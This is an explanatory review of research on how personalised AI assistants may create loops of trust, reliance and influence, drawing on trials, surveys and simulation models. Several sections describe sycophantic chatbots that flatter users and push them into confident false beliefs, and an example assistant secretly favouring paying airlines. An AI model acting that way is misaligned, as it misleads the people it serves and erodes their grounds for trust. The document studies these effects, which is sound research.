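# Feedback loops between trust, reliance and influence in personalised AI systems

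## What personalisation, trust, reliance and influence mean

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. Several of the most popular assistants now keep information about each user and adapt their answers to it. This could create a feedback loop. Users who get answers that suit them better may trust the assistant more, consult it more often and let it shape more of what they think and do. Each further conversation then gives the assistant more information to adapt to. Nobody has shown that the whole loop exists, and some recent experiments have found that personalisation has weak effects or none. Testing for the loop requires distinguishing several concepts that people conflate in everyday speech.

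Denise, an invented user, keeps the books for a small bakery and has an assistant with its memory feature switched on. In the first week she asks for spreadsheet formulas and mentions that she hates long explanations. The next week, the assistant's answers are short. In the third week she writes about her father, who is in hospital, and her brother, who should be helping but isn't. A few days later, the assistant includes a timetable in a reply about the bakery's payroll, and the timetable leaves hospital visiting hours free. By the fifth week another firm has offered her a job. She discusses the offer with the assistant most evenings, asks the firm for more money, and never rings the friend she would normally talk to.

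The short answers and the timetable are personalisation because the system changed its output according to information it held or inferred about one user. What Denise revealed about her family is self-disclosure. Her growing expectation that the assistant will help her is trust, while opening it every evening and acting on its replies is reliance. The assistant's influence is the difference between her beliefs, values or actions and what they would have been without it. That difference may include the phone call she didn't make.

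### How present assistants personalise

A language model produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalisation as making that distribution depend on the user as well. An ordinary model draws from p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), the probability of the next word given the words before it, while a personalised one draws from p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ stands for user i. Two people can then get different answers to the same question.

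The simplest way to give a model Uᵢ is to write it into the model's context, the text that the model processes before it replies. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, unchanged. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of two versions of this approach, in which 992 people talked with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. For memory-based personalisation, the researchers summarised a participant's past sessions at the end of each day and added the summary to the instructions for the next session. For profile-based personalisation (which the paper calls survey-based), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned each participant's answers to an intake questionnaire into a written persona that stayed the same all week. For example, "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". The difference between the two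 versions matters for any feedback loop because only the memory grows with use.

Commercial products mix these methods. In late 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all carry information from one chat into the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older system of separate saved memories and a newer one that keeps updating a broader summary. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, custom instructions (standing guidance from the user), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a reply, rather than searching the whole history every time. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is a set of topics that it saves during a chat, and paying users can also have it search their old conversations. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers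 about you* reports that Gemini compiles a profile from past chats, which paying users in the United States can now read and edit line by line. Gemini can add material from Gmail, YouTube and Search, and Google also lists Photos, Calendar, Drive and user-written instructions as sources.

Some users will have these functions on without having chosen them. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual plans, but excludes topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced a memory setting that is also on by default, though users must choose to connect other Google apps. Users also cannot always tell what an answer was based on. ChatGPT may list sources of personal context beneath a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of the factors that shaped the reply.

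Preference tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights. People rate or compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirk and others (2026) in which users preferred models fine-tuned on user preference data both to unpersonalised models and to models that received user information in a prompt. Tuning counts as personalisation only if the result adapts to the individual. Training one shared model on everybody's ratings may well change how it treats Denise, but it also changes how it treats everyone else. The ChatGPT setting "Improve the model for everyone" concerns shared models of this sort. It lets OpenAI use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models.

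### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that follows, which with a conversational assistant means consulting it and acting on its output.

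Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Denise believes that the formulas worked. She comes to feel that she can count on the assistant, plans to use it for the payroll, and then does so. The chain can be interrupted at any link, and people can rely on an assistant for reasons other than trust.

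Suppose the bakery's tax return is due at midnight. Denise has already caught the assistant in two mistakes about tax and expects a third, but she has no time to work out the figures herself, so she files what it gives her. She relies on it completely while trusting it little. With the payroll, she may be confident that the assistant would get it right and still do it by hand, because typing in everyone's hours takes longer than doing the sums. Lee and See describe this second situation among operators of machinery, who may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

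Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which puts it nearer to intention. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition, but object that defining trust by intention or behaviour confuses its effects with those of workload, self-confidence and other factors that lead people to act. The objection is especially strong for a feedback loop in which trust is claimed to raise reliance. A researcher who measured trust by counting how often people open the assistant would make that claim true by definition.

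Influence is harder to observe than trust or reliance because it depends on what a person would have done without the assistant. If Y₁ is what Denise does after consulting the assistant and Y₀ is what she would have done without it, its influence on her is Y₁ − Y₀, but only one of the two ever happens. Suppose the assistant advised her to ask for £6,000 above a job offer. She found this absurd and asked for £3,000, but without the assistant she would have accepted the original offer. The influence is £3,000 even though she rejected the advice, and a researcher who recorded only whether she followed it would have missed that influence. If she had already planned to ask for £3,000 and the assistant recommended the same amount, she could have acted on its advice without its changing the sum. Her own account can't settle which of these happened, since she may not know what she would otherwise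 have done, so researchers usually estimate influence by comparing groups of people with and without the assistant.

### Calibrated trust and overreliance

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task. Lee and See draw it as the diagonal of a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Overtrust lies above the line and distrust below it.

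A single level of trust for a whole assistant can be too high for some tasks and too low for others. Imagine that an assistant's answers are right 95 times in 100 on spreadsheet formulas and 65 times in 100 on tax. Denise asks about the two equally often and expects it to be right 80 times in 100 on either subject. Her expectation matches its average accuracy, but she overtrusts it on tax and wastes time checking formulas. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it does not vary with what the system is doing. They also want temporal specificity, which means that trust follows changes in capability over time. That is hard for people when a developer can replace the underlying model overnight.

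Overreliance is acting on the system's output when it is wrong, or when the user would have done better without it. Because it is a behaviour, it can happen without overtrust. If the figures in the midnight tax return were wrong, Denise overrelied on an assistant she rightly distrusted. Starting the return earlier might have prevented this, but a better-informed view of the assistant would not have.

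More trust and reliance can be helpful or harmful. When the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* developed a fault in its automated navigation, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. But Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) write that people who trust AI assistants too little can miss out on education, productivity and useful advice. They worry that these losses would fall unevenly, since distrust may be concentrated among older people and in communities that earlier technologies have disadvantaged.

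Some evidence even suggests that people who trust automation more can be better at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for the comparison group. One laboratory result about monitoring machines cannot be generalised far, but it is a reason not to treat a high trust score as a sign of harm. Trust and reliance become a concern when they rise faster than the assistant's reliability justifies.

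### Trust in competence and trust in good intentions

Denise could be right that the assistant can find her a cheap flight but wrong that it is trying to. Manzini and colleagues distinguish these two beliefs in a paper for the FAccT conference. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Intention trust, which they call trust in alignment, is the belief that it fits the user's values and interests. Both beliefs can also concern the company behind the assistant. In their example, a user sees an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Every booking may go through smoothly, so a record of good performance would not reveal this favouritism.

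The two kinds of trust probably respond to different things. A correct formula is evidence of competence, but very little evidence of whose interests the developer serves. A reply that mentions the illness of a user's father may seem caring, although it shows only that the system stored the fact. Whether personalisation raises either kind of trust is a question for experiments. Intention trust may also be the more durable kind. Drawing on studies of close relationships, Lee and See report that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. If this carries over to machines, a user who believes the assistant is on their side may forgive errors that would put off a user who only thinks it is accurate.

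Some philosophers reply that intention trust in a machine is a category error because a machine has no motives or commitments. On their view, people can rely on a machine, by predicting its behaviour and acting on the prediction, but cannot properly trust it. Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant cannot literally betray anyone. They answer that trust in a machine can derive from trust in its makers, that many users experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine, and that assistants are too opaque and variable for users to rely on prediction alone. The second point is enough for studying feedback loops, because an attitude can change what people do whether or not it makes philosophical sense.

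### Sycophancy and emotional attachment

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Kirk and colleagues describe sycophantic outputs that mirror the assumptions and stances in a user's prompt. Sycophancy is a property of the system's output, whereas trust is an attitude of the user. Sycophancy can increase trust when, in the user's interests, it should reduce it. For example, an assistant that told Denise her brother was entirely to blame might gain her trust while giving her less reason for it.

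Emotional attachment is a bond with the assistant itself. The user values its company and would miss it. Manzini and colleagues note that people form such bonds even when they know they are talking to a machine. The bond can lead them to assume that the assistant shares their interests. Attachment is distinct from trust. Denise can trust the assistant with formulas and feel nothing for it, and someone else may be fond of a companion chatbot but never take its advice on money.

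## The argument that these form a loop, and when a loop grows

The claim that personalisation feeds on itself rests on four premises:

1. Personalisation raises trust.
2. Trust raises reliance.
3. Reliance raises influence.
4. Reliance and influence give the system more to personalise on.

Denise's five weeks fit all of them, but she might have used the assistant just as often with its memory switched off, because of her father's illness and the job offer.

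Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe nearly the same loop. They call it a trust trap because the influence an assistant gains through trust and heavy use holds the user to the preferences the assistant has already learned. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) proposes that personalisation leads to persuasion through trust, but describes the link between personalisation and reliance as understudied.

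### Existence, strength and harm

The conclusion that a strong and harmful loop exists combines three claims: that there is a loop, that it is strong, and that it is harmful. Each needs something that the four premises leave out.

The loop can exist only if the effects occur in the same person. Suppose memory raises trust only among people who use an assistant for company, and trust raises reliance only among people who use it for work. A study of both groups together would find that, on average, memory raises trust and trust raises reliance, yet nobody would rely on the assistant more because of its memory. Even within one person, the effects can fail to connect if they involve different kinds of trust. Memory might raise Denise's trust in the assistant's intentions, while her decision to hand over the payroll depends on her trust in its competence.

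The fourth premise also doesn't lead back to the first on its own, because extra information raises trust again only if the system uses it and the user likes the result. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, only the memory-based assistant could use information from one day on the next.

All four premises could be true and the loop could still be too weak to matter, because its strength depends on the size of the effects. The usual measure of that strength is the loop gain, which is the size of a change after one full trip round the loop divided by its original size.

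Whether it is harmful depends on where it takes people. If Denise trusts the assistant too little on spreadsheets, a loop that raises her trust does her good until her trust matches its accuracy. Tomašev and colleagues' mathematical model gives another example. Their assistant keeps a running average of the user's past values and pulls the user towards it. If the user's circumstances stay the same, the average catches up with the user and the pull disappears. If circumstances drift steadily, the user trails behind them by

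lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × the speed of the drift,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. At the paper's default settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the lag for a user considered alone is 40 times the distance that circumstances move in one step. Without the assistant it would be 20 times. This counts as harm only because the model treats a good fit with prevailing norms as a benefit, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting some social changes can be a moral necessity.

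### A ring of four variables

An invented example shows how the strength of the links determines what a loop does. Put personalisation, trust, reliance and influence in a ring, and measure each in points above Denise's usual level. Every week, each variable keeps a share r of its last value and receives k times the last value of the variable before it:

new value = r × own last value + k × last value of the previous variable.

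With r = 0.8, a 10-point rise in trust shrinks to 8 points the next week and 6.4 the week after, if nothing renews it. With k = 0.1, the same rise adds 1 point to reliance the next week.

If all four variables are at the same level, each changes by a factor of r + k every week. They therefore shrink toward zero when r + k is below 1 and grow without limit when it is above 1. The same is true if they start at different levels, because the differences between them shrink relative to their average.

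If a software update raises personalisation by 1 point every week, then with r = 0.8 and no ring, personalisation would level off at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points. In the ring, a lasting rise in one variable raises the next by k/(1 − r) times as much, which is half when k = 0.1. The 5 points of personalisation produce 2.5 points of trust, 1.25 of reliance and 0.625 of influence, which adds about 0.31 points to personalisation. The loop gain is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Each further trip round the ring adds about 6% of what the previous one added, so personalisation settles at 5.33 points, about 7% higher than without the ring.

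With k = 0.3, each link multiplies its input by 1.5, so the loop gain is about 5 and the loop never settles. After 39 weeks, trust would be more than 100 points above its usual level.

The first four rows of this table, which have the same k and differ only in r, show that persistence matters as much as the strength of the links.

| Share kept each week (r) | Link strength (k) | Loop gain | Effect on a lasting push |
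|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.002 | enlarged by 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 | enlarged by 7% |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.20 | enlarged by 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 16 | grows by about 5% a week in the end |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 | grows by about 10% a week in the end |

A rise in trust increases reliance for as long as it lasts, whether that is days or months. An experiment that measured only the immediate effect of trust on reliance would find the same k in the first four rows. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) reports a similar result in a model of public trust and social disruptions, where a system that settled when memory of past events was short diverged once that memory was long enough. Persistence also complicates measurement. Denise might open the assistant this week out of habit, or because last week's answers changed what she expects of it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) treats these two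 processes, inertia and learning, as separate.

Real links would differ in strength, and one weak link can keep the whole loop from growing. If r stays at 0.8 and three links have a k of 0.3, but personalisation raises trust with a k of only 0.02, the loop gain falls from 5 to 0.34 and the loop settles. If personalisation had no effect on trust, this loop would not exist, however strong the other links were.

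### Plateaus and balancing loops

A trust questionnaire has a top score and Denise has only so many evenings, so growth has limits even though the loop itself sets none. The assistant also has less to learn from her fiftieth message about her brother than from her fifth. As the variables approach their limits, each link passes on less of any change, until the loop gain drops below 1 and the variables level off.

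*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) gives a theoretical example, with no data, of a user who is undecided between a false belief and a true one. Sycophancy pushes the user towards whichever side they lean to. The strength of this push is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery. The user's own reasoning pulls them back towards doubt, and this pull grows faster than the push as they become more certain. At one of the paper's settings, a flattery strength below 1 leaves the user undecided, while at 1.5 the user drifts to about 83% certainty and stops, according to a calculation from the paper's equation. A researcher who studied such users only at this plateau would find that more flattery hardly moved them, and might wrongly conclude that flattery had never affected their beliefs.

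Unlike these reinforcing loops, which enlarge a change, a balancing loop shrinks it. The more Denise relies on the assistant, the more of its errors she may see, which lowers her trust and then her reliance. Boredom could work the same way if replies in her favourite style become predictable, and so could worry about privacy if a reply reveals how much the assistant remembers and she switches its memory off.

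A balancing loop of this kind can determine whether the ring grows. At r = 0.8 and k = 0.22, everything in the ring grows by 2% a week. If errors that Denise notices cut the share of trust that survives each week from 0.8 to 0.7, the loop gain falls from 1.46 to 0.98 and growth stops, although the loop still multiplies the effect of a lasting push by about 40.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to errors, though slowly. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that repeated misleading explanations lowered participants' trust scores by an average of 0.005 per additional task, and that consistently good explanations helped to rebuild trust. People may be less wary of constant agreement than of plain errors. About 1.3% of the discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's sycophancy had damaged trust,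 while about 10% expressed positive feelings about it. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) even trusted the sycophantic model more.

Tomašev and colleagues put this weakness into an equation. The probability that someone uses their assistant is

P = exp(−γ(1 − s)d²),

where d is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, γ is how much a mismatch bothers the user, and s is the share of the mismatch that sycophancy hides. With γ at the paper's default of 5 and a distance of 0.5, an assistant without sycophancy has a 29% chance of use. With s = 0.8, the chance is 78%. The brake also fails when the user and the assistant are out of date together, because then there is no mismatch to notice.

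### How a population can stop checking

Errors restrain reliance only if users find them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks with an AI's help. The simulated AI does not personalise, but the model shows how growing reliance can stop the balancing loop that should limit it.

For each task, a person can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer without verifying it, or verify it first. Correct answers score 1, partly correct ones ½ and wrong ones 0, and a person's trust is the score they expect the AI's answer to get. Solving alone is worth the person's own chance of success minus the effort. Accepting is worth the expected score minus a small penalty. Verifying lets the person improve partly correct answers and catch some of the wrong ones, but it takes time. People usually choose the option that seems best, and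 a higher choice sharpness, θ, means they do so more consistently.

People then learn from the outcome by keeping a tally of correct, partly correct and wrong answers. Someone who verifies an answer records it correctly. Without verification, they have little idea how good the answer was, so Biswas gives the experience less weight and shifts it towards a better category. A wrong tax figure, for example, might be recorded as partly correct. High trust makes checking seem less worthwhile, so the people who most need to discover errors may be the least likely to check.

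The shift towards optimism is an assumption, and real people may not shift that way. *The Belief Update Gate* cites work by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback on performance fell back on rules of thumb that could lead them to rely too much or too little.

Biswas then lets people see one another. Accepting an answer unverified becomes more attractive by s times the share of a person's contacts who did so last time, where s is the strength of social proof. In a simplified version with only two options, careless and careful, the careless share u settles where

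u = σ(θ(su − c)).

Here c is the advantage of being careful, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The curve's slope is never more than ¼, so an increase in u raises the right-hand side by at most θs/4 times that increase. If θs is 4 or less, each careless person leads at most one more to become careless, and the population has a single resting point. Tipping requires θs above 4 and c within an interval, which Biswas's formula puts at about 0.26 to 0.34 when θ = 10 and s = 0.6. With those values and c = 0.30, a population could settle with either 7% or 93% of people accepting answers unverified, depending on where it started.

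Two resting points would create hysteresis, where a population that had tipped would stay careless even after social proof fell back to its old level. The full simulation produced no hysteresis. Populations that began with high trust ended in the same place as those that began with low trust at every level of s, even when θ was 30. Social proof still reduced checking. With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising s from 0 to 0.6 cut the verification rate from 29% to 0.2%. Adding social proof also raised overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a scale that counts 1 for each wrong answer accepted unverified and ½ for each partly correct one. Biswas attributes the lack of hysteresis to differences between people, chance, and changes in c as people learn, and therefore expects checking to erode gradually in practice, which would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

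Biswas also tried three remedies in a population with an s of 0.3 and overreliance of 0.49. Showing people when their contacts verified answers reduced overreliance to zero. Weakening social proof to 60% of its strength reduced it to 0.39. Making checks easier raised verification only from 4% to 12% and did not reduce regret, the value people lose by not making the best available choice. The ranking depends partly on how strongly each remedy was applied, because Biswas made visible verification more than three times as influential as visible carelessness. Weaker versions of that remedy produced only a partial recovery.

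### A perfect reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

Biswas's users learn from distorted evidence about the AI. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether a perfect reasoner would be safe. Their simulated user is Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she believes about its source.

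In their example she is unsure whether vaccines are safe and begins at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Vaccines are safe in this example, so each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger.
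3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply is true and chosen at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it is false.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

At these settings, each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. One such report moves her from 50% to 60% sure, so she is more likely to voice that worry in the next round and to receive another. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve, she is 99% sure of something false, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

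One study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users very rarely spiralled into confidence in a false belief. These spirals were significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when every reply was, half of the users spiralled. The other half became confident of the truth through an equally strong loop, because the chatbot always agreed and the loop amplified whichever opinion came first.

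Chandra and colleagues isolated the loop's effect in another simulation by replacing the sycophantic replies with random claims. These claims ignored the user's opinion, so her belief no longer affected the next reply. This chatbot also misled some users, but at every level it misled fewer than the sycophantic one did.

Two remedies helped without solving the problem. A chatbot that could report only true facts caused fewer spirals, but it could still choose facts that suited the user. Spirals were also less common when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how sycophantic it was. Her growing suspicion is a balancing loop, and it worked best against blatant flattery. Spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, then became rarer from 60% upwards. When the remedies were combined, the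 suspicious user did worse with a sycophant that told only the truth than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect.

The chatbot's sycophancy stays fixed in these simulations. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, and this second feedback loop sped up the spirals.

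### What a model can establish

Chandra and colleagues' result refutes the idea that only careless or irrational people could be caught in such a loop. Models are good for this kind of work because they show what a set of assumptions is enough to produce, and a researcher can remove one assumption to see whether the result still holds. They cannot show that real people meet the assumptions, and Biswas presents the model's results as hypotheses to test, not as forecasts.

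Each model also leaves out part of the loop. Biswas's model has no personalisation. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user returns for all 100 rounds, however suspicious she becomes. Tomašev and colleagues hold the assistant's influence constant rather than letting it rise with use, so their equations do not complete the feedback loop in the trust trap they describe in words. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) does link an AI that learns from its users to users who trust the AI, but the modeller chooses the strengths of both links. None of these models can be used to determine whether the gain of the whole loop is above or below 1 for actual users.

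An experiment can test one step of the loop at a time. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that a Bayesian who receives evidence chosen to fit their current guess grows surer of it without getting closer to the truth. They then gave 557 people three rounds with a chatbot to work out a hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% of participants found it, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot gave random examples that obeyed the rule, 29.5% found it and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

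Contrary to one of their predictions, a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than one instructed to contradict them (8.4% against 14.1%). The results still support the model's central claim about confidence, but the median participant took under six minutes, and solving a number puzzle is very different from dealing with a father in hospital. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines longer exchanges in real chat logs and reports that users and chatbots amplified each other's false beliefs.

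## Does personalisation raise trust?

Personalisation could raise trust in several ways. An assistant that knows how Denise's bakery pays its staff can give her more relevant answers, which are evidence of competence. It also saves her the effort of explaining her father's illness again. A reply that allows for visiting hours may make her feel understood. An assistant that keeps to a style she likes also becomes familiar, so she knows what to expect. But people grow familiar with any assistant they use often, even one that doesn't adapt to them, so the effect of personalisation is hard to separate from the effect of use.

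Research linked personalisation to trust before chatbots were common. *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) studied recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. The more personalised an agent seemed, the more customers trusted it, both in their reasoned beliefs about it (cognitive trust) and in how comfortable they felt relying on it (emotional trust). Familiarity also affected both kinds of trust. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for personalised health advice written by AI (Qin and others, 2024). It also cites a study in which users of a mental-health chatbot complained that its replies were generic and that it didn't remember previous sessions (Chaudhry and Debi, 2024).

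### A survey on emotional support

Amat-Lefort and colleagues tested the premise on 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who used chatbots for emotional support. In November 2025, they rated how much they agreed with a list of statements. Three measured personalisation: that the chatbot adapts to the user's preferences over time, remembers relevant details and fits its suggestions to the user's needs. Four measured trust, including "Overall, I trust the chatbot."

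The results supported the hypothesis that personalisation raises trust. Among people who gave the same ratings for privacy, humanlikeness and bias, those who rated personalisation one standard deviation higher scored about 0.26 standard deviations higher on trust. The link between privacy and trust was stronger, at 0.49, but this may be partly because one of the privacy statements begins "I trust the chatbot". The link between personalisation and trust was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and was not statistically significant in the British and American group.

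A survey that questions everyone once cannot show whether personalisation or trust came first. Amat-Lefort and colleagues fitted a model in which personalisation affects trust, but they assumed that direction. Someone who trusts a chatbot tells it more, so it has more to remember, and its replies then seem more personal. Someone who likes a chatbot may also rate it highly on everything. People whom a chatbot had put off were probably less likely to be in the sample. Any of these would produce the correlation that the survey found, as would a feedback loop.

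### Five days of relationship advice

The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues avoids most of these problems because it randomly assigned participants to a personalised chatbot or a control. All 992 participants filled in the same intake questionnaire. One group then talked to the memory-based chatbot, a second to the profile-based one, and the control group to one that started afresh every day. Each session lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the end, at similar rates in all three groups.

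The trial had no questionnaire on trust. The nearest measures were how competent participants found the chatbot and whether they would act on its advice. Participants also chose from seven pictures of their relationship with the chatbot to show how close they felt to it.

Akbulut and colleagues registered some outcomes in advance and corrected those results for the number of tests they ran. They did not correct the other outcomes, which were exploratory, so a few could have reached statistical significance by chance. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, a difference divided by a standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small. Asterisks mark significant results.

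| Outcome | Status | Change per session | Memory against control | Profile against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Preregistered | +0.19* | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| Conversation felt intimate or deep | Preregistered | +0.12* | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | Preregistered | – | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Preregistered | – | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information | Preregistered | – | +0.08 | +0.13 |
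| Competence | Exploratory | +0.15* | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Would act on the advice | Exploratory | +0.08* | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Exploratory | – | +0.17* | +0.10 |

The last two columns compare the groups at the start of the week for outcomes with a change per session, and at the end of the week for the others. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so the fair test of memory is whether that group's scores then rose faster than the control group's. They did not rise significantly faster for closeness, competence or willingness to act on advice. For closeness, the extra rise was 0.03 standard deviations per session. Averaged over the week, closeness was 0.03 higher in the memory group and 0.08 higher in the profile group than in the control group, and neither difference was significant.

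The suggestions in the table come from a task that followed the last session. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and expected a bonus for each one that was physically possible. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, ten of them plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread. Accepting the impossible ones counted as overreliance, which personalisation did not significantly change. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible list than the control group did. This result is exploratory, but if it holds up, it would be an increase in reliance where reliance was justified. The list of impossible uses is also open to dispute, because it includes tightening loose screws, which a paperclip can sometimes do.

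People may also have revealed more in the memory condition. An automated count of personal details in their messages rose in every group (d = 0.13 per session) and rose faster with memory (a further 0.08). Over the week, the memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures and the control group 3.04, a difference (d = 0.25) that narrowly missed significance after correction for the three comparisons between groups. The counts were exploratory, and participants' preregistered ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ.

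Only one preregistered comparison between a personalised group and the control group was significant. Measured against comfort with the chatbot, the profile group gained 0.29 standard deviations in comfort with experts relative to the control group. The corresponding gain for friends, 0.25, was not significant. Comfort with friends and experts held steady in the profile group, while comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups. After the study, participants in all groups were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend (by 0.62 standard deviations), an expert (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26).

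Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a lot of questionnaire data seems like a machine and so doesn't replace human advisers, whereas one that recalls the previous day's conversation seems more like a person. The second half of this explanation fits poorly with the control group, where comfort with human advisers also fell even though the chatbot recalled nothing.

### Why personalisation seemed to put people off on the first day

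The largest effect of personalisation in the table is negative. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, with effect sizes of −0.35 and −0.41. These are larger than they would be on the usual scale because Akbulut and colleagues divided by the variation that remained after removing stable differences between people. Dividing by the full variation, calculated from the variances they report, gives roughly −0.23 and −0.26.

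They suggest that participants may have resisted a chatbot that seemed to know them before any rapport had formed. That could be true of the profile group, but not of the memory group in the same way, because the memory group's chatbot had no information about participants on the first day.

A footnote in the paper gives a simpler explanation. Both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control chatbot from the first day. Their instructions warned against generic replies and explained at length how to use personal details well. In the versions printed in the appendix, they also told the model to match the user's emotional tone and avoid catastrophising, which the control instructions did not. Any of these differences could have made the advice less convincing. They also affect every other comparison with the control group, including those that showed no effect.

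The gap shrank during the week, mostly in the profile group. Going by the reported coefficients, that group began about 0.4 points below the control group on the seven-point scale and ended less than 0.2 below, while the memory group went from about a third of a point below to about a quarter. So there is no sign in the trial that either kind of personalisation made people more willing to take advice. After the study, people in the personalised groups were also slightly less likely than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable (d = −0.23 for memory and −0.16 for the profile, both exploratory).

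### Repeated exposure as the cause of rising trust

Closeness, perceived competence, usefulness and willingness to act on advice all rose over the five days, including in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure to a chatbot, rather than personalisation, changed most outcomes. An earlier trial by Kirk and others (2025), which they summarise, also found that memory had no effect on how engaging people found a chatbot, though it made them see the AI more as a friend than a tool.

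Denise's trust rose for five weeks while her assistant's memory was on, but the trial suggests that much of the rise might have happened without it. Use and trust could still reinforce each other, but that loop would not depend on personalisation, so switching off the memory would not stop it.

The evidence for an effect of exposure is weaker than the evidence about personalisation. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot, but everyone had five sessions, so there was no group with less exposure to compare them with. Participants also answered the same questions five times, and their answers may have drifted upwards for reasons other than exposure. If they all took the topics in the order listed, the last day was about planning a real conversation, which invites practical advice more than the first day's reflections on what makes a relationship healthy. The analysis also covers only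 people who finished, and those who warmed to the chatbot may have been more likely to stay.

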